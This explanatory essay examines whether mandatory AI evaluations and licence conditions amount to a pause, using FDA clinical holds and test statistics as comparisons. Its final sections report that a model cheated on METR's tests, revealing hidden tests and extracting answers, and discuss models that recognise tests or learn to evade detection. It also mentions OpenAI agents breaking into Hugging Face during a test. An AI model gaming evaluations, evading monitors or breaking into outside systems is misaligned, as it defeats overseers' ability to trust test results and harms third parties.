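# Can mandatory evaluations and licence conditions halt AI development, and when is that a pause?

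## What counts as a pause, and what counts as regulation

Governments use mandatory evaluations and licence conditions to make an activity depend on proof of safety. A mandatory evaluation is a test that the law requires. A licence condition is a requirement that a licence holder must meet, and a holder who breaches it can lose the licence. Regulators have used both for decades on medicines, aircraft and power stations. Legislators and researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Under the stricter proposals, an authority could stop a developer from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Campaigners have asked for what sounds like a different measure, a pause, which would stop a whole class of AI work regardless of any single model's test results.

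In practice, a pause and regulation can be hard to tell apart. Suppose one law forbids everyone to train models above a certain size for six months, and another forbids it until the developer has passed a safety test. If the test takes six months to prepare and carry out, a developer who wants to start training such a model in January cannot start before July under either law. If nobody yet knows how to pass the test, the second law stops training for longer than the first.

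The laws still differ in whether a developer can affect when it resumes training. The six-month law makes a careful company and a careless one wait until the same day, even if neither has made anything safer. Under the test law, the careful company may be training by March while the careless one is still waiting. That advantage disappears if no company can pass the test, and much of the dispute about AI rules is over how likely that is.

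### The terms

Most of the vocabulary has a familiar counterpart outside AI.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause (moratorium) | A stop on a whole class of activity, for a set time or until a general condition holds, whatever any single system's test result | A town issues no permits for new holiday flats for a year while it writes a housing plan |
| Strong regulation | Binding rules under which a system that meets stated conditions may proceed and an authority can stop one that does not | A lift may carry passengers only while it meets the safety code |
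| Licence | Permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, usually with conditions | A driving licence that obliges the holder to wear glasses |
| Mandatory evaluation | A test that the law requires | The periodic roadworthiness test for cars |
| Red line | A capability, behaviour or use that the law prohibits outright | The ban on selling alcohol to children |
| Suspension | A temporary stop on one licence holder or one product, usually until somebody corrects a fault | An inspector closes a restaurant kitchen until the owner has dealt with the rats |
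| Recall | Taking back or disabling a product that customers already have | A carmaker calls in cars with faulty airbags |

An exit condition is whatever must happen before a stopped activity may resume. For the restaurant, it is a clean kitchen, which the owner can achieve alone. A de facto moratorium stops a whole class of activity through refusals, delays or impossible conditions, without any rule declaring the stop. For example, a town has a de facto moratorium on building if it turns down every application for ten years without ever voting for a freeze.

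A mandatory test can halt an AI model only if a further rule requires developers to halt a model that fails. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, developers must evaluate any model that poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules describes evaluation by standardised protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also lists duties to reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, but gives no score below which a model must stay off the market.

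Red lines also vary in what they demand of the authorities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts prohibitions by whether they target a capability, a use or an outcome. Prohibiting a capability, meaning something a system can do however anyone uses it, implies testing in advance. Prohibiting a use implies policing conduct, and prohibiting an outcome implies incident reports and liability after the harm. A red line will therefore stop a model before release mainly when it concerns a capability and somebody is checking for that capability. A ban on using AI for fraud, for example, leaves the developer free to train and sell a model that could commit it.

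The AI Act defines recall separately from withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Recall covers systems already supplied to the organisations that use them, while withdrawal keeps a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall includes disabling a system's use, so for a model that runs on the developer's own servers it can amount to switching off access. But once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), other people have copies on their own machines. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it very challenging to prevent the use of a powerful model after that point.

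### The stages at which a rule can bite

A developer first plans a training run and secures the chips and data for it. The model then goes through pre-training, in which it learns from a very large body of text and other material. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Staff may use the model internally, including for further AI research, before or without any release. Release makes the model available to outsiders, and continued service keeps it available. Development covers both stages of training and the research that goes into them. Deployment means making the model available outside the company.

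According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, which summarises the Commission's reading of the AI Act, obligations for a general-purpose model apply from the start of pre-training through every later phase. A developer who learns that a training run will cross the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before the run has finished. Notification does not itself stop training, but it makes an authority aware of a run that could be stopped.

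Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, divide the power to halt AI work into three capacities: restricting training, post-training, and inference (running a trained model). A government can have one capacity and need another. If a dangerous model already exists, for example, limiting new training runs does nothing about it, and the government has to control where and how the model runs. They add that developers also make progress through better algorithms. A cap on large training runs does not restrict that research, and each improvement lets a developer do more under the cap.

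Release is the simplest stage to stop on its own, because the developer keeps the model and can still train it and use it in-house. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Ending service for a model already in use affects customers more, since they lose something they rely on, but it can also leave development running. That same month, a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models from all their users.

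A company can pause internal use of a new model while the public continues to use older ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff observed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It wrote new evaluations based on those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. An order that only banned release would not have covered this model, because nobody outside the company was using it.

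Developers can also pause the later stage of reinforcement training separately, as OpenAI showed in August 2026. During a test in July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously capable at cyberattack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement training for the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products also continued.

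According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI and the press called all of this a pause. In the terms used here, it was closer to a self-imposed suspension, because it covered one developer's work and, for the large run, had an exit condition. No law required it, and by its own account OpenAI set the requirements itself.

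Stopping one stage of AI development can stop others. Reinforcement training works by running the model repeatedly, so an order against inference that covered research would halt that training too. It would also halt evaluation, because testers have to run a model to test it, and a blanket stop could then block the tests that might justify lifting it. OpenAI faced a version of this problem after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided workload by workload what could resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure environments.

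A stop on pre-training has the opposite weakness. It prevents new base models, but developers can still improve existing models through reinforcement learning, use them for research and sell them. Anyone who proposes to "halt AI development" therefore has to say which of these activities they mean, and most well-known proposals have covered only one or two.

### The 2023 letter and the kinds of pause

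The best-known request for a pause was narrow in this way. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It said the stop should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how verification would work.

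This was a full pause because it applied to every laboratory and no test result would have exempted anyone. But it covered only training above a certain level of capability, and the signatories wrote that they were not asking for "a pause on AI development in general". They wanted developers and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They did not say what should happen if the protocols weren't ready by then. The letter asked for the pause first, but it also made separate demands that belong to regulation: new authorities, tracking of large computing resources, auditing and certification, and liability for harm.

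That September, a group of forecasters, activists and AI safety researchers held an online debate about pausing AI and found they disagreed on what a pause meant. In October 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander sorted their positions into five in *Pause For Thought*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten. One was the Simple Pause, the pause requested in the letter. Alexander noted that the organisers could find nobody to argue for it. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might come in one jump afterwards, and any country that ignored the pause would catch up.

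Alexander's Surgical Pause addresses these objections through timing. AI safety research goes better with advanced models to experiment on, so the stop should come just before dangerous AI arrives. It should last slightly less time than the lead that the more careful developers have over their rivals. A leading company could do this alone. Alexander conceded, though, that nobody may know when danger is close or how long the lead is. A surgical pause therefore needs a way to detect danger, and a mandatory evaluation that can trigger a stop would be one.

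In 2023 the plan relied partly on company promises, which have proved unstable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them.

Under the Regulatory Pause, development of the largest models stops until the government has built an agency modelled on a drugs regulator, which then examines each new frontier model for signs of danger. The moratorium thus turns into strong regulation when the agency opens. David Manheim, whose proposal Alexander was describing, went further in merging the two. *What's in a Pause?* (Manheim, 2023) sorted future models into those to ban, those that need approval and those that anyone may deploy. It called for national laws that, from 2025, would forbid training or deploying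 any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. Manheim called this a moratorium, but it could equally be called a licensing scheme. The law would have worked as a pause until the body existed, because no such system could have gained approval, and as regulation once the body began approving systems.

Alexander's remaining positions are No Pause and a Total Stop, the latter for people who expect AI systems to deceive regulators or to be dangerous even during testing. A proposal close to the Total Stop has since drawn about 134,000 signatories. It is a September 2025 statement, listed by the Future of Life Institute, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, and strong public support for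 doing so. The proposal is a pause because no developer can meet these conditions by improving its own model.

Common usage has moved the other way. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a 2026 commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes the serious version of the pause as a conditional, coordinated slowdown at the frontier, triggered by agreed risk thresholds. That description covers both strong regulation, where a threshold stops only the model that crosses it, and a pause, where every developer must stop when any model crosses the threshold.

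There are three competing views of conditional rules. One is that they are effectively a pause, because the conditions will be too hard to meet and the result will be what Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, called an indefinite de facto ban. Another is that they are ordinary regulation, like the rules for drug makers and airlines, because a developer that meets the conditions may go ahead. The third is that they are too weak to halt anything, because among forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, Perez found only seven with binding requirements to stop, and none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

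## Who has to prove what before a system may proceed

The number of AI models a conditional rule stops depends largely on how the law treats a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. Approval regulation stops such a model, because it forbids an activity until the developer proves to an authority that it meets the required standard. Under a blocking power, the authority has to prove a specified danger before it can stop the developer, so the same model may be released.

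Driving tests and criminal trials are familiar examples of the two arrangements. An examiner who can't tell whether a learner drives safely refuses the licence, and a jury that can't tell whether a defendant is guilty acquits.

### A worked example

Suppose developers finish 100 new models in a year. The evidence shows that 30 are safe and 10 are dangerous. For the other 60 it is inconclusive, perhaps because the tests found no dangers but could have missed some.

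| What the evidence shows | Models | Under a blocking power | Under approval regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Inconclusive | 60 | Go ahead | Stop |
| Dangerous | 10 | Stop | Stop |
| **Total stopped** | | **10** | **70** |

The two regimes treat 40 of the models identically. They differ only on the 60 inconclusive cases, where the law's default decides the outcome, so a blocking power stops 10 models and approval regulation stops 70. If better tests settled 50 of those 60 cases, the regimes would differ on only 10 models. But if a new type of model appeared and the tests were inconclusive for all 100, a blocking power would stop none of them, while approval regulation would stop them all and become a de facto moratorium.

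The better default depends on what the inconclusive models would do if released. Suppose that 6 of the 60 are dangerous (also an invented number). Under a blocking power, those six would be released. Approval regulation would stop them, but it would also hold back 54 harmless models, nine for every dangerous one. This is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as holding back a harmless one. In general, let p be the share of inconclusive models that are dangerous, H the harm each of those would do, and B the benefit lost by holding back a harmless one. Stopping them all is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)B.

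Much of the disagreement over AI approval is about these three quantities. Someone who thinks a single model could cause a catastrophe sets the harm (H) so high that even a tiny probability (p) justifies requiring approval. Someone who sees AI as ordinary software expects little harm and mostly notices the lost benefits (B). Those losses also depend on how long the stop lasts. Withholding a useful model for a month forfeits far less than withholding it permanently, so stopping by default is easier to defend when developers have a quick and known way to get approval.

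The default also affects how much evidence anyone gathers. A developer who needs approval to sell a model has a reason to test it thoroughly and hand over the results. Under a blocking power, the developer may benefit from not testing, and the authority has to find the danger itself, which few authorities are well equipped to do. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. A blocking power therefore needs an accompanying rule that requires developers to test their models and disclose what they find.

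The outcome also depends on how much evidence is required. An authority that may block a model on reasonable suspicion could stop many of the 60, and an approval body that accepts thin evidence could let most of them through. Drug regulation, the comparison that advocates of AI approval cite most often, mixes the two defaults.

### How a new drug gets permission

Before a company can sell a drug in the United States, it must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, explains. This kind of requirement is called approval regulation. The company needs human trials to produce the proof, but a different default applies to starting those trials.

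*Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for drug trials. It exempts drugs intended only for tests in glassware or laboratory animals. Before giving a drug to people, a company must file an investigational new drug application with a plan for each study, details of how it makes the drug, and the laboratory and animal results that led it to conclude that a trial would be reasonably safe. The company must also commit to having an ethics board review the studies.

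An application to start a clinical trial takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or earlier if the FDA allows it, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. The FDA can therefore block a trial, but if it does nothing during the waiting period, the trial may begin without its explicit approval.

Trials in which participants have not given informed consent, such as some emergency research, are an exception. They may not start without the FDA's written authorisation, so the agency's silence is not enough. The rules are therefore stricter when the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it. Supporters of requiring approval for AI could cite this rule, since most of the people an AI-assisted cyberattack would hurt have not agreed to that risk.

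A clinical hold delays a proposed trial or suspends one already running. Nobody may receive the drug in a trial that has yet to start. In a running trial, the company may not enrol new participants, and those already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. For a first-phase trial, the FDA can order a hold on any of these grounds:

- The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
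- The doctors running it lack the training or experience to do so.
- The brochure that describes the drug to them is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application lacks the information needed to assess the risks.
- A trial for a life-threatening disease shuts out men or women who have it because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

For later phases, the FDA can also object that a study's design is clearly too poor to meet its own objectives.

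To stop a trial on the ground of missing information, the FDA does not have to show that the drug is dangerous, only that the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples, including impurities that are not described well enough to assess their hazard and animal studies that do not support the proposed dose. *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, likewise lists the need for more safety data among the concerns behind holds. So although a drug trial may start by default, the FDA can stop many trials whose safety evidence is inconclusive. An AI authority with a similar ground could stop most of the 60 models in the example, while one that had to prove danger could stop none of them.

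The FDA tries to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless participants face an immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. To get the hold lifted, the company must answer every deficiency the FDA identified, and the FDA must then reply within 30 days. A hold reverses the default for that trial, because the company cannot resume until the FDA says so, even if the FDA misses that deadline.

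The company can ask for reconsideration. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and it may terminate the application after five inactive years. If the FDA sees an immediate and substantial danger to health, it can terminate the application at once and hold a hearing afterwards.

A drug that gets through is tested on larger groups in stages. According to the eCFR text, first-phase trials generally involve 20 to 80 people, second-phase trials no more than several hundred, and third-phase trials up to several thousand. The company may not market the drug during the trials. It asks for marketing approval only after they end, and at that stage it bears the burden of proof from the start.

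### How often the FDA stops a trial

FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, an interview about the agency's research, reports that its drug centre received 1,410 first applications to begin human trials in the 2013 fiscal year and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. More than half of the 125 became active within a year of the hold, so at most 62, under 5% of all the applications, were still stopped by then. The most common reason for a hold was a problem with manufacturing or product quality. Drugs for rare diseases fared about the same as drugs for common ones.

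Holds are more frequent where the evidence is weaker. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 applications for trials of plant-based drugs that the FDA received up to 2020. About a quarter were put on hold or withdrawn at first review because they contained too little information or raised safety concerns. This figure covers different years and includes withdrawals, so it is not directly comparable with the 8.9%, but it suggests that the same rules stop a much larger share of applicants in fields where it is harder to say exactly what the product is and does.

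A hold can last a long time. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* mentions a year-long one on a gene therapy from bluebird bio. Still, the counts show that an authority can have broad power to stop research without halting the field. An AI regulator with the same power could stop more than 9% of models, because drug companies can consult long-standing guidance on what the FDA expects, and a company with a hopeless case may never apply. The 2013 figures also cover only permission to begin trials, which is a much lower bar than permission to sell.

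### Proposals to approve AI models

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for binding rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites their paper among others for the idea of applying stricter rules to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, as the EU AI Act does. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but an authority can know it before training starts, while it often learns what a model can do only after training.

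Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sketches a scheme that governments could tighten in steps. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans are safe enough. Eventually some training runs might need approval. Models would also be checked before release. If independent tests failed to show that a model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the model would stay unreleased, and regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

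*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for frontier AI. It emphasises preparation. It lists three recommendations as urgent for anyone who wants effective approval regulation within a few years, and four more that governments should seriously pursue before applying such regulation to frontier models. Preparing first avoids the gap in Manheim's 2023 plan, which would have worked as a pause until its reviewing body existed.

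A later legal paper, Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), compares three American agencies that a government could copy. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it, and it requires features that prevent accidents. The AI equivalent of those features might be isolating a system from outside networks and protecting the model's weights from extraction. The FDA stays in contact with the developer at every stage, so that fewer risks are discovered only after approval. Mark and Scher apply approval to training, to the release of weights and to access through the developer's own servers. They doubt that ordinary agency procedure can keep up with AI and want Congress to give the regulator the flexibility to act quickly.

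In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more doubtful that drug regulation suits AI, and the drug rules give some reasons for doubt. A trial application has to name the condition the company wants to treat, the dose, the patients and how long they will take the drug, so the FDA can assess whether that use is safe. A general-purpose AI model has no such list of uses. The same model can tidy a spreadsheet or look for holes in a bank's security. A regulator could approve it for certain uses only, but would then have to monitor how customers used it. Drug regulation has a milder form of this problem, since the trial rules do not cover doctors who prescribe an approved drug for some other condition.

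Drug trials also limit the damage by starting with a few dozen people, which works because a bad drug mostly harms those who take it. The number of people using an AI model is a much weaker guide to how many it could harm. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's test. A regulator could still require developers to release models in stages, but it would need to check that the first stage was contained as well as small.

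Approval is still possible despite both difficulties, but the FDA's 30-day clock and hold letters would be easier to copy than its ability to tell a company what evidence is missing, such as which animal study to repeat. If an AI regulator could not say what further evidence would satisfy it, developers would have no obvious way to reverse a refusal.

### Large firms and delayed benefits

In an October 2026 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Companies would have to convince a regulator that a product was safe before releasing it. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the interview, adds that Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at around a billion dollars and thought AI should face at least that sort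 of requirement.

Opponents of approval could quote the same figure, because the largest AI companies can afford a billion dollars and most of their would-be competitors can't. Big companies can also hire staff to deal with regulators, and may help write the tests. If approval is expensive enough, a rule meant to control the leading companies ends up protecting them from competition.

Belfield replies that a computing threshold would not affect small companies. Only five to ten of the biggest companies train frontier models, each perhaps once or twice a year, and the cost of a single training run is rising towards billions of dollars, which no start-up or university could pay. Compliance would add a small fraction to the developer's costs.

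This is a good answer for a start-up that builds products on somebody else's model, but less good for a company trying to become the eleventh frontier developer, which would face the approval cost just as it was running short of money. It also depends on frontier models staying expensive. Belfield accepts that the case for the whole scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms or new ways of spreading out training changed that. A regulator could then raise the threshold and miss dangerous models, or leave it alone and catch many more small developers.

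The objection about delay is harder to answer, because a threshold doesn't help people waiting for a useful model from a large company. Drug regulators reduce this problem by letting some patients take an unapproved drug outside clinical trials, which is called expanded access or compassionate use. A similar rule for AI could let hospitals or security teams use a model while it is still under review.

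Early access can set back the company that grants it, though. RAPS describes how the FDA partly halted a trial by CytRx, a drug company, after the death of a patient who had received the drug on compassionate grounds. Cases like this make companies reluctant to give desperate patients early access. An AI developer might also hesitate to offer early access if one bad incident could stop the main release.

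How much the delay matters depends on B in the worked example. A 30-day review of a coding assistant does little harm to its users, but a two-year review of a model that speeds up medical research could lead to deaths, and the approval requirement would then have to prevent a lot of harm to be justified. A time limit on the regulator helps only if the law specifies what happens when it runs out, and under the FDA's rules the outcome is different before and after a hold.

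### What people have proposed since 2025

Recent proposals disagree about who should lose when the evidence is unclear, even when they use the same comparisons. The mildest gives nobody the power to stop anything. Hatheway wrote that in May 2026 the White House was considering a pre-release review of new models that would not necessarily block any of them, and objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

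A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports his argument that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards. This could be approval regulation or a blocking power, depending on whether a model fails the standards until someone shows that it meets them, or the authority has to show that it falls short.

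By October Anthropic was backing a draft bill that put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to take its evidence to a federal judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, also allows development by default, but the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

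Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed moving from voluntary to mandatory testing. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes his plan for a standards body backed by government, funded by industry and overseen by a board with an independent majority. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

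The sequence avoids requiring developers to pass tests before anyone can pass them, but it depends on the tests becoming reliable and on someone deciding when they are. Until then, a developer could ignore a bad result. The plan also leaves open how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

Other proposals put the burden on developers from the start. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval before anyone could deploy an advanced system, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed in December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. A testing requirement still needs a rule for inconclusive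 results, because without one, two regulators could run the same tests on the same model and reach opposite decisions.

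## What a mandatory evaluation can establish

Tests leave many models in the inconclusive group because it is much easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer system during a test can clearly do so, but if it fails, the testers may have picked the wrong system, given the model poor tools or stopped too early.

### How a test becomes a legal trigger

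The police breath test has all the parts that a legal trigger for AI would need.

| Part | Breath test | AI capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Blowing into a tube | A collection of problems, such as finding flaws in software |
| Effort to get a true result | The driver must blow hard and long enough | Testers give the model good tools, instructions and time |
| Score | The amount of alcohol in the breath | The share of problems solved, or a figure calculated from it |
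| Threshold | The legal limit | A limit that the law or a regulator sets |
| Consequence | The driver may not drive | The developer may not train, use or release the model |

A model tested with poor tools gets a low score, much as a driver who barely blows into a breathalyser gets a low reading. AI testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. A police officer can see that a driver isn't blowing properly, but a regulator may not notice weak elicitation, and a developer who would lose money from a high score has little reason to point it out.

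METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculates a widely shared score called the time horizon for new systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of making a slow Python program run faster. METR then has the model attempt each task six times and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has even odds on a task that takes a person two hours, however fast the model works. To elicit the model's abilities, METR first tries it on separate practice tasks, chooses the software through which it will use tools, and fixes failures caused by the set-up.

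METR's score has no legal effect. To use it, a legislature would have to add a threshold and a consequence. The EU AI Act already attaches a mild consequence to evaluations. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a model can enter the Act's systemic-risk category because evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or because the Commission decides that it has them. The developer then has extra duties but may carry on. Caputo expected the Act's computing threshold to matter more in practice because it gives a clear cutoff. But he warned that the threshold may miss models that gain their abilities by reasoning for longer when they run, and only a test would catch those.

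### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a model's safeguards fail when somebody asks for help with an attack. Testers ask n times, and the safeguards hold every time. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

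(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if one trial fails.

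Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high for a popular model. If people made ten million dangerous requests a year, that rate would produce 100 failures.

Current evaluations are much smaller than 300,000 trials. METR's time-horizon test takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. A safeguards test of that size with no failures would show only that the failure rate was below 0.3%. Short trials are quick to repeat, but a realistic cyberattack attempt might last an hour. At that length, 300,000 trials run one after another would take 34 years, or about 12 days with 1,000 copies of the model running at once. People would also have to check the doubtful results.

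A single trial can be enough to prove that a model is dangerous. If the model carries out an attack that the law requires it to be incapable of, the testers need only confirm that the result was real and that no fault in the test made the attack easy. An authority with the power to block a model could therefore build a case from one good demonstration, while a developer who has to prove a very low failure rate needs hundreds of thousands of trials without a failure.

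### When the formula fails

The 3/n formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure.

Repeating the same task breaks the assumption of independence. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If testers ran 300 different requests 1,000 times each, they would have 300,000 trials, but only 300 independent results if the model treated each request the same way every time. The upper bound would then be 1%, which is 1,000 times higher than if all the trials were independent.

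Real use also differs from testing because attackers keep searching until they find a request that works, and they can then share it. A weakness that testers would meet once in a million random trials could become common within a day.

The formula can also fail if a capable model recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only 30,000 of 300,000 clean trials then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, more trials don't help. Testers can look for this by mixing tests with ordinary requests and checking whether the model can tell them apart, or whether it behaves better on the tests.

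Current models show signs of recognising tests, though these are hard to turn into a percentage. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" but did not report how often the model recognised tests. Without that rate, a regulator could not correct the 3/n bound.

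METR measured cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On its standard set-up, it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Cheating is weaker evidence of test recognition than a direct measurement would be, but a model that looks for the hidden tests is at least working out how testers will score it.

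METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, METR added, since it might have learned to evade detection. A clean result can therefore mean that a model is safe or that it has become better at hiding its faults. METR thought evaluators could not tell these apart through ordinary pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

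### One model with three scores

METR also couldn't give GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable time horizon, because the estimate depended on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a law had prohibited the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour limit |
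|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Goes ahead |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Stops |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Stops |

Every row uses the same model and the same test runs. With a 100-hour limit, the middle row would change to "Goes ahead". METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

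METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring useful work, since a customer who wants a program doesn't want a stolen answer. It suits a safety law less well, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score and is more likely to stay under the limit, even though breaking into the hidden tests is itself a worrying skill. Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, because a model that copies the answer to a week-long task hasn't shown that it can do a week's work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

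METR also thought that the wording of the instructions could affect how often models cheat. A law that relied on this score would therefore need to specify how testers word the instructions and treat cheating, before anyone knew which choices would favour which developers.

In the end METR relied on judgment. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. That may well be right, but a law with a fixed numerical limit would not let an evaluator reason this way, and one that did would leave developers less certain about what they had to achieve.

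### Where the test stops working

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was then using. Even after METR (2026) enlarged that set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, up from 14 before. An evaluation with such a limit can show that a model exceeds it, but not by how much.

A legal threshold therefore has to fall within the range that the test can measure. All three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol exceed 10 hours, so a 10-hour limit would have stopped the model regardless of how METR treated the cheating. But the confidence interval for the lowest estimate extends down to five hours, so a developer would have grounds to dispute the result.

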